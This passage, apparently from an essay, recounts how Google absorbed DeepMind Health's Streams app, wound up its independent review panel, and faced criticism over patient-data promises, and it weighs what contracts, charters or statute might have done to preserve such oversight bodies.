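The request about the business model was mainly about trust. The reviewers had seen no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and every contract they had read restricted what DeepMind could do with it. But they thought people who did not know how the company would make money would suspect a hidden motive. They also worried that hospitals might become locked in to DeepMind's software, so they welcomed the company's plan to build many features of Streams as modules that a hospital could easily replace.

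King replied on 15 June that the company would share its ideas about the business model once they were further along, and that it had prioritised proving its technology over charging for it. He offered nothing on Alphabet. He promised more clarity about the hospital contracts, but this did not meet the recommendation on lasting commitments, because those contracts were already binding and the panel had asked about non-binding promises.

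### The announcement of November 2018

Five months later, on 13 November, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the team behind the app would join Google. It said access to Google's scale was one of the reasons DeepMind had joined the company in 2014. The team would stay in London under King but become part of Google Health, a new division led by David Feinberg, who had run a large American hospital group. Streams, which had used no AI until then, would become "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere".

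The announcement did not mention the panel. Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times* reported that the company would wind it up, citing a person close to the situation. BIIA reposted her article as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity and that, because DeepMind Health was about to join a global effort, it was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future".

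Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind would scrap the panel "at least in its current form", which left open the possibility of a different panel. Google apparently talked in 2018 about restructuring it, but King's later announcement of the completed transfer did not mention a successor panel. The June 2018 report was the panel's last, and no final report on the lessons of the experiment seems to have followed.

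Many accounts date the closure to April 2019. On 15 April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was disbanding the panel, and other outlets repeated this as current news. Google had cancelled a separate AI ethics council earlier that month, and Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* presented the two events together. However, Research Professional News had already linked the panel's end to the November announcement. The panel may have formally continued while Google considered a new form for it, but the decision to end the existing panel was five months old.

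### The promise about Google

The move also revived the oldest suspicion about DeepMind Health. In 2016 Suleyman had assured the public that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and the unit's website made a similar promise. Hern's (2018) *Guardian* article, *Google 'betrays patient trust' with DeepMind Health move*, reported that critics accused the company of breaking it.

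Powles made the accusation most forcefully, telling The Verge in *Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app* (2018) that the whole app was now a Google product and that arguing over the wording was "a sleight of hand". In ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*, Phil Booth of medConfidential said that DeepMind Health's staff had promised not to give data to Google, so DeepMind's owners had given Google the staff, "data included".

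DeepMind answered that the hospitals controlled the data and would continue to. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won’t share patient data with Google ‘at this stage’* quoted tweets in which King wrote that the data belonged to neither DeepMind nor Google. He added that the contracts had not moved to Google "at this stage" and would not move without the hospitals' consent. The Royal Free gave Digital Health News the same assurance. Huppert, who had stepped down as chair in June under a term limit the reviewers had set themselves, told the *Financial Times* he was confident Google would handle the data judiciously.

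On the ordinary meaning of Suleyman's words, he could not keep DeepMind's promise once the contracts moved. He had ruled out any association between hospital records and Google's products and services, and Streams was about to become one of them. If the promise meant only that Google would not combine the records with its users' accounts or use them to sell advertising, the move did not break it, and these critics did not claim that Google had done either.

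The hospitals' consent to changing their contracts did not solve this problem, because Suleyman had given his assurance to the public and no hospital could release him from it.

DeepMind could have settled the question in June, when the panel asked what "connected" meant. A clear answer would either have ruled out the move or warned patients that the promise was narrower than it sounded. Powles told the *Financial Times* that she had always considered the promise meaningless without a contract behind it.

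### The transfer and what followed

The transfer took ten months, and on 18 September 2019 DeepMind (2019) announced that its health team had officially joined Google Health. King, who wrote the announcement, said the hospitals had been given time to ask questions and to choose whether to continue. According to ITPro, five trusts signed contracts with Google: Moorfields Eye Hospital, University College London Hospitals, Imperial College, the Royal Free, and Taunton and Somerset. Yeovil declined and told the BBC it did not need Streams "at the current time".

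By then the move had grown to include research projects. In November, The Verge had reported that research such as the work on eye disease would stay with DeepMind and only the team working on commercial applications would go. King now said that the eye scan and radiotherapy partnerships would also continue as part of Google Health. In November he had also said that nothing would change until hospitals had carried out any necessary engagement with patients. His September post stressed the hospitals' consent but did not say whether anyone had consulted patients.

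In August 2021 Google confirmed that it would soon decommission Streams, Business Insider reported. Olsen wrote in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that nearly all the NHS trusts had already stopped using the app. The Royal Free planned to keep using it for the near future, although its five-year partnership was almost over. Google was breaking up its health division at the time, and Feinberg had just announced that he was leaving, but the company said it had decided to drop Streams before the reorganisation. It chose to concentrate on Care Studio, a tool for searching patient records that it was testing in American hospitals.

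The patients had no more success in court. Andrew Prismall, whose records were among those transferred, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He complained that the companies had obtained the records under a contract that allowed uses beyond patient care, stored them before Streams was in operation, and used them to improve their commercial prospects.

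Prismall brought a representative action, in which one person sues for a whole group and everyone in it must have the same interest in the claim. The court therefore had to consider the weakest case any member might have. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) describes the judges' hypothetical patient, who had visited hospital once for nothing sensitive and had perhaps posted about it on social media. This person could not reasonably expect the visit to remain private, so the claim failed for everyone.

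The High Court struck out the case in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024). The case never reached trial, so neither ruling cleared the companies of misusing records. But the outcome left patients who objected to the transfer with little prospect of suing as a group for such misuse.

### Why the panel closed

The timing is consistent with DeepMind's explanation that the panel no longer fitted the organisation, because the panel reviewed DeepMind Health, which was about to disappear. Earlier in 2018 the company had agreed to pay the reviewers, recruited three new ones and accepted a yearly assessment against the panel's 12 principles. It is unlikely to have done this if it already planned to close the panel.

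The argument that a British panel did not suit a global effort is weaker. The unit had an American research partner, the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the Streams team was staying in London, and King described all four Streams partnerships as NHS partnerships. The reviewers had written their principles for use in any country and expected to apply them as the business spread. Google could have added members from abroad or kept the panel only for its British contracts. The reorganisation was a good reason to change the panel's terms, but it did not require Google to abolish the panel.

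Disagreements may explain why Google did not make the effort. Disputes about the panel's effectiveness had "dogged" it, according to the *Journal* excerpt on Slashdot, and Engadget reported that members had questioned whether DeepMind could remain independent of Google. Reviewers who doubted that their work was useful would not have fought hard to keep the panel.

There is little evidence, though, that Google closed the panel to escape criticism. Members reportedly complained that they saw too little and could not enforce their advice, and a panel with those weaknesses did not burden the company much. The panel's public reports had been friendly, and its former chair defended Google's handling of the data on the day of the announcement. Powles and medConfidential were much more troublesome critics, and closing the panel did nothing to stop them.

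The reorganisation gave Google a reason to close the panel, and even a fairly weak reason was enough because nothing obliged Google to keep it. The reviewers had signed a pledge with DeepMind Health but had no contract that would have outlasted the unit. Google took ten months to get the hospitals to agree to new contracts, but it apparently needed nobody's agreement to end the panel.

### What might have kept it going

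Hospital trusts might have protected the panel through their contracts. A trust could have made outside review a condition of letting DeepMind process its data, and required the review to continue if the contract passed to another company. Google would then have had to keep the panel or ask each trust to waive the condition.

Some trusts would probably have agreed to drop the panel. Five of the six accepted Google's terms, and Yeovil left because it did not need the app, not to protect its patients' privacy. The Verge noted that the contracts had break clauses but that using them would embarrass the NHS as well as DeepMind. Still, a trust that did so would have had to justify dropping the panel to its patients, whereas in 2018 only a company spokesperson had to justify it.

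Outside funding would have helped less. The panel's budget was trivial for Google, and there is no sign that DeepMind closed it to save money. A charitable foundation could have paid the reviewers to write a final report, but it could not have given them access to DeepMind's staff, contracts and systems. Without that access, they would have had to work from outside, much as medConfidential did.

A charter could have guaranteed the panel a minimum term and required DeepMind to give public reasons for ending it. It would also have had to bind Google, because a promise by DeepMind alone would have been open to the same objection as its promise about patient data. There were few models to copy. In the panel's second report, Huppert said the reviewers knew of only one similar body, the Guardian Council at Yoti, a digital identity company.

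But Google's direct involvement did not guarantee that an advisory body would last either. Google announced its own AI ethics council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned within days. On 1 April thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, over her comments about transgender people and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google ended the council on 4 April (Becker's Hospital Review, *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*), barely more than a week after it began (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

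The council failed because people objected to its members. Suleyman had chosen the health panel's members well, and it lasted more than two years with few objections to them. Both bodies were vulnerable, however, because the company could end either one as soon as it became inconvenient. Joanna Bryson, a council member who had defended it against the charge that it was just for show, could only say in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that she hoped Google would find another way to discuss hard problems.

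Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, has given an outside body much firmer legal standing than the panel had, and moving a product team to another division would not be enough to abolish it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and the trustees may not directly hold its stock, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026).

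Even so, the rules allow the trust's power to be amended, although it has no end date, and a company held by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust also does a different job from the panel's. It influences the whole company by choosing directors, but someone would still have to read the hospital contracts and find out whether an alert button confused tired doctors.

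A statutory body would have been the hardest for Google to remove. Silicon UK reported that the ICO expected the measures set out in its audits to remain in place after the move, and no reorganisation at Google could close the regulator. However, the ICO enforces the law, and the panel was meant to ask for more than the law required. To replace the panel fully, Parliament would have had to create a body with the power to inspect technology companies in the NHS and publish its opinion of their conduct. Such a body would also have covered DeepMind's competitors, but Parliament could not have passed the legislation in the five months between the panel's warning and the announcement.

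A clause in the hospital contracts would therefore have been the most realistic way to protect the panel, because the contracts already existed and the trusts could refuse a transfer. It would have kept the panel in place only while the hospitals remained customers, and nearly all of them had stopped using Streams by August 2021.
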